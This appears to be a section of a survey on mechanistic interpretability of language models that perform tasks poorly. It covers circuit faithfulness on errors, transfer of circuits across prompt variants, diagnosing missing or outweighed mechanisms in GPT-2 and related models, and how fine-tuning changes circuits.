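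Keeping only the prompts a model answers correctly could badly mislead a researcher, as GPT-2 small's results on another task show. Rai and colleagues tested the model on entity binding, in which the prompt says which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. It was right 50.4% of the time with two objects, 37.4% with three and 22.6% with five. Picking one of the listed objects at random would give 50%, 33% and 20%. A researcher who kept only the correct answers would still have about half of the two-object prompts, even though the model shows almost no sign of being able to do the task.

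The errors also depend on the answer's position. With eight objects, accuracy was 43.4% when the answer was the first object, but 10.6% for the fourth and 11.2% for the seventh. If the other positions resemble the fourth and seventh, removing the prompts the model gets wrong would raise the share with the answer in first place from an eighth to more than a third. A circuit search on the remaining prompts might then find a mechanism that favours the first object, and the researcher could mistake it for one that matches objects to boxes. Rai and colleagues avoided this by leaving GPT-2 out of their circuit analysis for the task.

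### Reporting both groups

A better approach is to report results for all prompts, then separately for those the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend this for circuits, and also recommend reporting the number of prompts in each group. For tasks with more than two options, they suggest counting how often the circuit gives a wrong answer that differs from the model's.

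A circuit's overall score can reveal almost nothing about whether it reproduces the model's errors. In one test, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 indirect-object prompts, so a circuit could reproduce none of these errors and still agree with the model more than 99% of the time. The original 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 96% under mean ablation but reproduced only 15.2% of the errors.

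On some tasks, circuits reproduce errors less well than correct answers partly because the model's errors have small margins, so a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can reverse the choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers whose margins were equally small. On difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's connections matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. It matched 46.7% of the correct answers with similarly small margins, so it was no worse at reproducing errors than at reproducing these answers. On the indirect-object task, the circuits still reproduced correct answers better than errors when the margins were similar.

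Including more errors in the circuit search improves agreement on errors but reduces agreement on correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in one search method, average agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

They had more success by restoring parts of the model that the 26-head circuit leaves out. They chose 63 combinations of attention head and position and tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The share of errors reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Biasing the original circuit towards the repeated name, with the same drop in agreement on correct answers, reproduced only 20.4% of the errors. The added heads therefore carry information about which prompts the model will get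 wrong.

Some of that information comes from the object. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced, and replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from the word "snack". The circuit then chose the correct name on 107 of them. So the object can affect which name the model chooses, as well as whether it outputs a name at all. This makes it harder to guess what happened on the prompts about keys, since the object could have affected either.

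### Whether prompts of one task share a circuit

The model may use different mechanisms even for prompts it answers correctly. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote several variants of each task. They used 600 prompts per variant to find a circuit containing the top 5% of the model's connections, then evaluated that circuit on 200 prompts from another variant. They counted the transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than resampling the test prompts could explain.

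Across three models and four tasks, 43 of 136 pairs of variants transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and seven in neither. For GPT-2 small, all three pairs from a task about continuing repeated sequences transferred in both directions. Of the model's seven indirect-object pairs, six transferred in only one direction, and the other, which compared ordinary names with labels such as "Person X", didn't transfer in either.

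A failed transfer doesn't necessarily mean the mechanism is different. The table shows GPT-2 small's accuracy on six indirect-object variants, the faithfulness of each variant's own circuit, and the faithfulness of the circuit from prompts that mention the subject first.

| Variant | Accuracy | Own circuit | Subject-first circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject first | 99.6% | 85% | 85% |
| Indirect object first | 98.8% | 59% | 55% |
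| Letter labels | 99.8% | 83% | 77% |
| Passive | 94.8% | 52% | 85% |
| Added sentence | 68.4% | 56% | 89% |
| Three people | 60.8% | 56% | 68% |

On the last three variants, the subject-first circuit is more faithful than the circuit found on the variant itself. The circuit search evidently worked better on some prompts than on others, so when a circuit transfers in only one direction, it may only mean that one of the two circuits is better. Rai and colleagues add that when accuracy differs a lot between variants, faithfulness may drop because the prompts are harder rather than because the mechanism has changed.

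The comparison between names and letter labels is more informative, because the model performs both variants almost perfectly. The circuit found on names, with both name orders mixed, had a faithfulness of 56% on letters, compared with 83% for the letters' own circuit. The letter circuit had a faithfulness of 60% on names, compared with 73% for the names' own circuit. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.30, while circuits from two halves of the same variant had an index of 0.58. The mechanisms probably differ somewhat, though the subject-first circuit's 77% faithfulness on letters suggests they also have much in common.

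Rai and colleagues also repeated some GPT-2 comparisons by patching each connection directly instead of estimating its effect from gradients. The circuits for names and letters still did not transfer in either direction. But the circuits for ordinary prompts and for prompts with an added sentence, which had transferred only one way, now transferred both ways. On the prompts with an added sentence, the ordinary circuit scored 95%, compared with 92% for those prompts' own circuit.

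The added sentence mentions the correct name again, and GPT-2's accuracy on these prompts is only 68.4%. The model seems to use much the same circuit even when it performs the task less reliably. Nainani and colleagues also found all the original heads on such prompts. However, the faithfulness score compares average margins, so it doesn't show whether the circuit fails on the same prompts as the model.

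#### Same heads, different signals

The answer also depends on how finely a researcher divides the model. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compares two indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small that differ only in which name comes first. The same attention heads were important in both, but the sparse-autoencoder features were completely different. When "Mary" follows "and", the model finds the answer using a feature that marks it as the name after "and". When "Mary" comes first, that cue no longer works, and the model instead uses a feature for the likely main topic of the text.

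Two prompts can't show how general this pattern is, but *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar one in several models. Circuits for individual indirect-object prompts fall into distinct clusters, and the attention heads receive different signals in different clusters.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests that different connections don't necessarily mean different mechanisms. Besides the copying task in the previous section, it tested subject–verb agreement with common and rare words. The circuits again had different connections, but they transferred broadly, and the connections that most of them shared recovered nearly all of their accuracy in all five models. This doesn't contradict the transfer failures that Rai and colleagues found, because they changed the structure of the prompts or the type of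 label, while this study changed only how common the words were.

#### Grouping prompts before the search

A circuit's high faithfulness on a dataset doesn't show that the model uses only one mechanism for it. Rai and colleagues showed this when they mixed equal numbers of indirect-object and sequence prompts and searched for a single circuit in GPT-2 small. The sequence circuit had a faithfulness of −47% on indirect objects, and the indirect-object circuit had 24% on sequences. The mixed circuit had 63% on both. Of its connections, 39% came only from the indirect-object circuit, 32% only from the sequence circuit, and 27% from both.

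They propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method scores every connection on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar patterns of important connections, and finds a circuit for each cluster. On a mixture of the two tasks in GPT-2, it produced seven clusters, each containing prompts from only one task. It also separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, its clusters were not consistently more informative than random groups.

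This kind of grouping might also help with a model that often fails. The connection scores depend on which answer is correct, but the method doesn't sort prompts by whether the model got them right. A researcher could therefore form the clusters first and then compare accuracy between them. On the audit's 300 prompts, this might show whether the model uses different connections for the prompts about keys than for the rest, though nobody appears to have tried it.

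## Whether the mechanism is missing, incomplete or overridden

Grouping prompts can show where a model fails, but not why. A model that is right half the time may have nearly all of the right mechanism or none of it, and a patching result means something different in each case.

### Four explanations

Suppose a prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks what colour the pencil is. If the model often gives the wrong colour, there are at least four possible explanations:

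- No mechanism: the model ignores the question and follows a shortcut, such as naming the first colour in the list.
- A missing step: some components register that the question is about the pencil, but nothing uses this to find the pencil's colour.
- A poor signal: every step exists, but one of them receives information that is too weak or too blurred to use.
- An outweighed mechanism: the mechanism favours "blue", but other components favour "yellow" more strongly.

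To compare these explanations by patching, a researcher can use a corrupted prompt with the same description but a question about the lighter.

| Explanation | Expected patching effects | What should raise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | None, unless the corruption also changes the shortcut's cue | Only supplying the answer |
| Missing step | Early components affect later activations but not the output | Supplying the missing step's output |
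| Poor signal | Small or inconsistent effects along the whole route | Copying the signal from a prompt where it is clear |
| Outweighed mechanism | Consistent effects in the right direction, but too small to decide the answer | Amplifying the mechanism or removing its opponents |

The first two explanations can't be told apart from the output alone. In both cases the model gives the same answer whichever object the question is about, so the clean and corrupted runs barely differ and recovery scores are meaningless. To distinguish them, the researcher has to check whether information about the question reaches any later component.

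A missing step and a poor signal are also easy to confuse. If the model produces a clear signal on some prompts, the researcher can copy that signal into the model's run on a prompt where it fails. If no prompt produces a clear signal, the step that should produce it is probably missing.

Supplying the answer raises accuracy under all four explanations. If a researcher adds a large enough vector in the direction of "blue" just before the unembedding, any model will answer "blue", even one with random weights. A successful repair therefore supports one explanation over the others only if that repair should fail under the others.

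### The Colored Objects task

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied this kind of question in GPT-2 Medium. They had first considered GPT-2 small, but it did poorly on the task. Each prompt contains a worked example with its answer, followed by a description of three new objects and a question about the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium answered with one of the three new objects' colours on all 1,000 prompts, but chose the right one on only 49.6%, compared with 33% expected by chance.

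A pure shortcut can't explain this score if the questions ask about each object equally often. A model that ignored the question would give the same colour for all three objects in a description, so it would be right exactly a third of the time. GPT-2 Medium is right about half the time, which with 1,000 prompts is about 11 standard errors above chance.

Merullo and colleagues used path patching to find the circuit, which works in three steps:

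1. Duplicate-token and induction heads register that the word "pencil" in the question has occurred before.
2. Content-gatherer heads, mainly 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15, carry information about the question to the final token.
3. Mover heads at the final token attend to the three colours and copy the one they attend to most. Heads 15.14 and 16.15 contribute the most, 28% and 13% of the logit difference.

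They also looked for the indirect-object circuit in the same model, which preferred the correct name on all 1,000 prompts. The first and last steps are much the same, but the middle step is reversed. Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 use the repetition of a name to reduce the mover heads' attention to that name. The one negative mover head, 19.1, lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Here it attends to the repeated name, so it helps the model, unlike the negative heads in GPT-2 small.

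Merullo and colleagues compared the top 2% of heads at each step of path patching. Of the 32 heads in the indirect-object circuit or the Colored Objects circuit, 25 were in both. The three inhibition heads and the negative mover are only in the indirect-object circuit, and three content gatherers are only in the Colored Objects circuit. Circuits in the same model don't always overlap this much, since only four of the greater-than circuit's 18 components belong to the Colored Objects circuit.

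#### Blocking the content gatherers

To test the second step, Merullo and colleagues stopped the content gatherers at the final token from attending to the question. Accuracy on 1,000 prompts fell to 35%, which is not clearly different from chance. When they did the same to three randomly chosen heads from the same layers, accuracy was 49.9%. Blocking attention to the object's name alone had nearly the same effect as blocking the whole question. Blocking attention to the word "color" did not reduce accuracy.

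This is good evidence that GPT-2 Medium has a working mechanism, since nearly all of its advantage over chance depends on one identifiable route. Without that route, the mover heads paid less attention to the correct colour when it came first or third in the list, but not when it came second. They may have a default preference for the middle colour, a shortcut that the content gatherers only partly overcome.

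#### The inactive heads

The inhibition heads, which only the indirect-object circuit uses, are still active on Colored Objects. They attend to the answer in the worked example and to the three new colours, but they don't favour the two wrong ones, so their signal can't help the mover heads choose between the three. It does slight harm, because replacing these heads' outputs with those from another prompt improved the logit difference by 1% to 3%. The negative mover, which also belongs only to the indirect-object circuit, puts most of its attention on the first token of the prompt and typically less than 5% on the colours.

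Merullo and colleagues predicted that the model would do better if these heads attended to the wrong colours. In the pencil example, they made each head put half of its attention from the final token on "black" and half on "yellow". They changed nothing else, so the heads' weights stayed the same and the later layers ran as usual.

| Heads adjusted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head | 78.1% |
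| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

With all four heads adjusted, the model got 441 of its 504 errors right and made no new ones. The gains from the two separate adjustments, 28.5 and 31.9 percentage points, can't be added directly because accuracy would exceed 100%. They can be compared by assuming that each adjustment raises the correct colour's margin over the best wrong colour by the same amount on every prompt, and that the margins follow a normal distribution. Under these assumptions, adjusting the negative mover raises the margin by about 0.8 standard deviations, adjusting the inhibition heads raises it by 0.9, and adjusting all four heads raises it by 1.5. The combined effect is about 90% of the sum, so the two adjustments seem to work largely independently.

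The mover heads also changed as expected from the indirect-object circuit. On the prompts the model had originally answered correctly, they attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the logits as before. Heads that had mattered more for the output before the adjustment tended to gain more (rank correlation of 0.69).

### What the repair demonstrates

The researchers could make this repair only because they knew which two of the three colours were wrong, and therefore which one was right. They call the intervention a proof of concept and use it mainly to show that the inhibition and mover heads work together on more than one task. It explains why GPT-2 Medium fails less well than the jump from 49.6% to 93.7% suggests.

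The result for the negative mover is the least informative, because accuracy would rise under any of the four explanations. This head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so pointing it at the wrong colours directly lowers their scores. The result does show that many of the failures were narrow. If the head lowers both wrong colours by the same amount, the correct colour trailed the highest-scoring wrong colour by less than that amount in more than half of the 504 errors.

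The result for the inhibition heads shows more, because most of their effect passes through the mover heads. (Head 12.3 also lowers the logits directly, but not by enough to explain the gain.) It shows that the last step of the mechanism works, with the mover heads copying the remaining colour when they get a clear signal about which colours to avoid. But it doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium could produce that signal.

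If the researchers had instead pointed the inhibition heads at the two colours that the unmodified model ranked lowest, the intervention would have used the same heads and the same kind of signal, but no outside information. It would probably have strengthened whatever answer the model already ranked highest, right or wrong, and left accuracy near 49.6%. Most of the 44-point gain therefore depends on information the researchers supplied.

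Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model has a bottleneck, in which the content gatherers' signal isn't fully formed by the time the inhibition heads run. The positions of the heads partly support this. A head can read only what earlier layers have written, so inhibition head 12.3 can't use the output of content gatherer 12.15 in the same layer. But content gatherers 11.6 and 11.7 are in an earlier layer than all three inhibition heads, so at least part of the signal is available to them.

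A missing step is just as plausible. In the indirect-object task, the inhibition heads use repetition to identify the name to suppress. In Colored Objects, the repeated word is the object, and the new colours needn't repeat. The model would need a step that turns "the question is about the pencil" into "avoid black and yellow", and GPT-2 Medium may never have learned one. Inhibition also may not be part of the model's mechanism for this task, since the content gatherers already direct the mover heads to the colour to copy. In that case, the repair added a second mechanism rather than fixing the first.

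A fairer test would strengthen a signal that the model already produces, for example by multiplying the content gatherers' outputs by 1.5 on every prompt, without using the correct answers. If accuracy rose well above 49.6%, the signal was right but too weak. If it didn't, the signal was probably wrong on the prompts that failed, or something else determined the model's answer.

These tests don't address every cause of error. Mover head 19.15 attends too strongly to "brown", and to a lesser extent "orange", and promotes them even when they appear only in the worked example. Merullo and colleagues attribute a large portion of the errors to this head's response to "brown". On those prompts, the mechanism may work properly but be outweighed. The errors behind the 49.6% accuracy can therefore be of several kinds.

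### Signals that are crowded or wrong

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) gives a more specific account of a poor signal, in GPT-2 small. It first examines the link between the S-inhibition heads and name-mover head 9.9. Singular value decomposition can split a head's output weight matrix into 64 parts, each of which writes along a single direction. For most S-inhibition heads, one part accounts for much of the communication with head 9.9. Removing that part weakened head 9.9's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%, except in the case of head 7.3.

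The signal along such a direction indicates a position. When the researchers replaced head 8.10's output with a point on its line, moving the point one way made head 9.9 attend less to the first name in the sentence, and moving it the other way made head 9.9 attend less to the second. The same values worked whatever the names were.

In the paper's second task, the model must recall an item from a list. Accuracy falls as the list gets longer and varies a lot with the item's position. One dimension is enough to separate two names, but a long list needs many pointers. The researchers found that these pointers share a space of only three dimensions, and that the model has trouble copying the right item when the space holds many of them. Changing the representations in this space, or editing the weights, often improved accuracy by over 20%.

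Unlike the bottleneck in Colored Objects, this explanation predicts that performance should decline gradually as the number of items grows. The same question about outside knowledge applies to the repairs. If a researcher moves the pointer separately on each prompt, the move can convey which item is right. An edit to the weights is the same for every prompt, so it can't contain the answers, and an improvement from it is better evidence that the model's own signal was usable.

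A signal can also be clear but wrong. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained GPT-2 models on synthetic school mathematics problems and read information from their activations with small classifiers called probes. When a model computed the wrong quantity, its activations had usually already wrongly marked that quantity as needed for the solution or as ready to be computed. Probes could detect some of these mistakes before the model wrote the first step of its solution. This suggests that the later steps worked correctly but used wrong information. But a probe shows only that the activations contain the information. To show that the false mark causes the error, a researcher would need to correct the mark and see whether the model then computes the right quantity.

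### Components that others outweigh

The main study of outweighed mechanisms is *Failure by Interference*, which tested seven models on closing parentheses in code. The models' vocabularies have separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so the researchers divided the task into four parts, one for each token. All seven models were perfect on one and two parentheses, but every GPT-2 model scored 0% on four.

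For each attention head and each relevant MLP neuron, the researchers checked which of the four tokens its output favoured most. They called a component sound if it favoured the right token at least 70% of the time on two or more parts of the task. In CodeLlama-7b, a model trained for programming, a single head in layer 30 was almost perfect on all four parts, better than the whole model's average of 96%. The researchers conclude that models fail because their many unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones.

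The researchers then multiplied the outputs of the highest-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2, which raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. The same method improved arithmetic accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points. Unlike the repair of Colored Objects, this method doesn't supply the answer to each prompt. They chose the components using training prompts and amplified whatever those components produced.

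But each part of the task has only one right answer. Prompts in the fourth part always need four parentheses and differ only in the number inside them. A component that promoted four parentheses in every context would be 100% accurate on that part without counting anything. Amplifying it would raise accuracy there from 0% but lower it on the other three parts. The repair supports the idea of an outweighed mechanism only if one set of multipliers works on all four parts.

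For the same reason, a component must be accurate on at least two parts before there is any evidence that it responds to the prompt. Such components are rare in the GPT-2 family, as the table shows.

| Model | Heads accurate on one part | Two parts | Three parts | Four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (144 heads) | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium (384 heads) | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large (720 heads) | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
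| GPT-2 XL (1,200 heads) | 38 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeLlama-7b (1,024 heads) | 27 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

In GPT-2 small, one head and no neurons passed. CodeLlama plausibly has a good mechanism that other components sometimes outweigh. GPT-2 small has little that could be outweighed, so its failure on four parentheses seems at least as likely to come from a missing mechanism as from an overridden one.

The study also found that most components that promote the right token promote wrong ones too, though less strongly. The model's answer then depends on the sum of these small differences across many components, so patching any one component would have little effect.

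### The same task in stronger models

Another way to investigate a weak behaviour is to study it in models that perform it well. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models, using the 154 checkpoints saved by the models' developers. They searched models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters for the circuits behind four tasks, which were indirect object identification, greater-than comparison, subject–verb agreement and gendered pronouns. At each checkpoint they took the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

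Models of different sizes learned each task after similar amounts of training, and the relevant heads appeared at about the same time. Induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers between 2 and 8 billion. Individual heads didn't always keep their roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, but the model's performance held steady.

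Tigges and colleagues compared circuits over time by calculating the Jaccard index between each circuit's components and those of earlier circuits, giving more weight to the more recent of these. Larger models had higher and steadier scores, but some circuits still changed considerably late in training.

They needed a different measure to find out whether the algorithm changed along with the heads. For each of three steps in the indirect-object circuit, they calculated

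$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\text{effect of the heads with the expected role}}{\text{effect of all heads that could act at that step}}$$

The first step backwards from the output covers name movers and copy-suppression heads, the second covers the S-inhibition heads that feed the name movers, and the third covers the induction and duplicate-token heads that feed the S-inhibition heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the first step. They stayed stable through the rest of training and were also high in the larger models. The models differed slightly. For example, the 160-million-parameter model doesn't use duplicate-token heads.

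This is encouraging for anyone who studies small models, but we can learn little from it about weak behaviours. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and all but the smallest model reached about the same final performance. They left the 70-million-parameter model out of the comparison of algorithms because it never learned the indirect-object task. For the other models, they began measuring only once every type of head had appeared. They also warn that circuits from early checkpoints, where performance is poor, are "generally not meaningful". Their results show only that models that do the task well do it in similar ways.

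Researchers could still use the early checkpoints to test whether their methods can identify a missing step. If induction heads appear before name movers, there should be a short period in which a model can detect the repeated name but can't yet copy the other one. Checkpoints from that period would provide a known example of a missing step.

The comparison also becomes harder as models grow. Merullo and colleagues ranked heads by their direct effect on the output in two larger GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Large, five of the top ten heads for indirect objects were also in the top ten for Colored Objects. In GPT-2 XL, none of the top ten were shared, although several heads still played the same role in both tasks. Studying a larger model may therefore show which kinds of steps a task needs, but not which heads to look for in a small one. He and colleagues found that even models with the same architecture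 can need different numbers of heads.

### Fine-tuning a weak model

Fine-tuning gives a closer comparison because the weak and strong models start from the same weights. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used a task in which the prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and then asks about one of them. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, where chance is 14%. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%.

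They found a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B and tested the same heads in the other models, with every other head mean-ablated.

| Model | Extra training | Whole model | Llama-7B's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less. In the two arithmetic models, the original 72 heads did better than the full Llama-7B, so training had improved the existing circuit. Training had also extended the circuit, since the arithmetic models' own circuits have 175 heads, including almost all of the original ones. Patching showed that each group of heads kept its function. In every model, the circuit finds the position of the right object and then fetches the object from there.

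To locate the improvement, Prakash and colleagues gave Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model the same prompt and copied some heads' outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially.

The first of these results doesn't show that fetching is the step that improved, because the fetching heads come last and their outputs include the benefit of every earlier improvement, as with any denoising patch on a late component. The heads that pass on the position come earlier, so the gain from copying them is better evidence that the signal in Llama-7B was poor. As in Colored Objects, the better signal comes from outside, but this time a related model computed it from the same prompt, so no researcher had to know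 the answer. The patch also worked even though fine-tuning could have changed how the heads represent the information.

Prakash and colleagues conclude more broadly that if fine-tuning keeps the mechanism, researchers can study it in the strong model and apply what they learn to the weak one. This is most useful when the weak model struggles, but Llama-7B wasn't struggling much, since its 66% accuracy was far above the 14% expected by chance.

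*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) also starts from a task that the model can already do. Further training on indirect objects amplified the existing heads, including negative and backup heads, so a behaviour can get stronger without the heads that oppose it getting weaker. In other experiments, the researchers trained models on corrupted data, which disrupted the mechanism, and then retrained them on the normal task. The circuits for the relearned mechanisms had faithfulness scores of 95% and 96%.

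#### Starting from low accuracy

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that the models in these studies already did the tasks well. They chose five kinds of mathematical problem on which the original model was weak and trained it directly on those problems. Accuracy rose from 18.3% to about 80% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7% to over 90% on number sequences.

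They searched for circuits containing 5% of the model's connections throughout this training. Most of the components stayed the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. They conclude that fine-tuning mainly rewires a circuit, whereas earlier work had described it as adding components to an intact circuit.

Part of this difference may come from how the two studies count. A component stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does, so components will usually change less than connections even if the rewiring is modest. The training also differed. Prakash and colleagues used models trained on something other than the test task, while Wang, Hu and colleagues trained on the task itself, which is more likely to create new mechanisms. The studies therefore disagree less than they first appear to. Both find that most of the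 original components remain, and neither shows that a model with very low accuracy already contains the mechanism it will use after training.

Wang, Hu and colleagues also found highly faithful circuits before training, when the model was mostly wrong. Faithfulness was above 80% on four of the five kinds of problem and 77.5% on addition and subtraction. When the researchers altered some of the problems, the circuits were much more stable than those in a model with random weights. They take this as evidence that the circuits are valid regardless of the model's accuracy, which seems to contradict the warning from Tigges and colleagues.

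Both views can be right, because a faithful circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, and most of this model's answers were wrong. A circuit that reads numbers, detects that a number should come next and outputs a plausible one could be faithful and stable without containing any arithmetic. The comparison with random weights can't rule this out, since a random model does none of those things. A better comparison would be a circuit from the same model on prompts that call for a number but no calculation. If the two circuits were nearly the same, we would learn little about addition from the first.

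### Whether to study weak behaviours

Researchers differ on what to do when a small model performs a task badly. Hanna and colleagues, Rai and colleagues, and Tigges and colleagues all prefer tasks that their models can do, mainly because a negative result is otherwise hard to interpret. If patching finds nothing, the mechanism may not exist or the method may have missed it. Anything patching does find may be a shortcut. The drawback of this preference is that researchers learn mostly about easy tasks, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that harder ones may follow different patterns.

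Merullo and colleagues moved to a larger model instead, as many others do. The task stays the same, but a circuit in GPT-2 Medium doesn't explain why GPT-2 small fails. GPT-2 Medium was also unreliable, getting half of the prompts wrong. Switching models makes most sense when the researcher cares more about the task than about the model. Someone who wants to explain the smaller model can take hypotheses from the larger one, but has to test each step again in the smaller model.

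Other researchers study behaviours because the model performs them poorly. The work on lists and parentheses aims to explain failures that are hard to predict from the outside well enough to fix them. Merullo and colleagues hope that knowing the steps a model uses will help researchers predict which problems it will get wrong, and a circuit for a task that the model always gets right is little help with that.

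This third approach is worthwhile even without high accuracy, but the model's answer should depend on the information that makes it right. A researcher can check this before any patching by changing only that information and counting how often the answer changes. GPT-2 Medium meets this condition on Colored Objects with 49.6% accuracy, while a model with the same accuracy on a two-option task might not. It also helps if the failures follow a pattern, such as being more common with longer lists or the colour brown, because the researcher can then test whether the explanation predicts that pattern. If the researcher repairs the model, the repair should be the same for every prompt or use only signals that a model computed from the prompt, so that the researcher doesn't supply the answer.

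If a behaviour meets none of these conditions, it is better to move to another task or a stronger model. GPT-2 small on the boxes task is probably such a case. Its accuracy was close to guessing and depended heavily on the object's position in the list, which is what a shortcut would produce.
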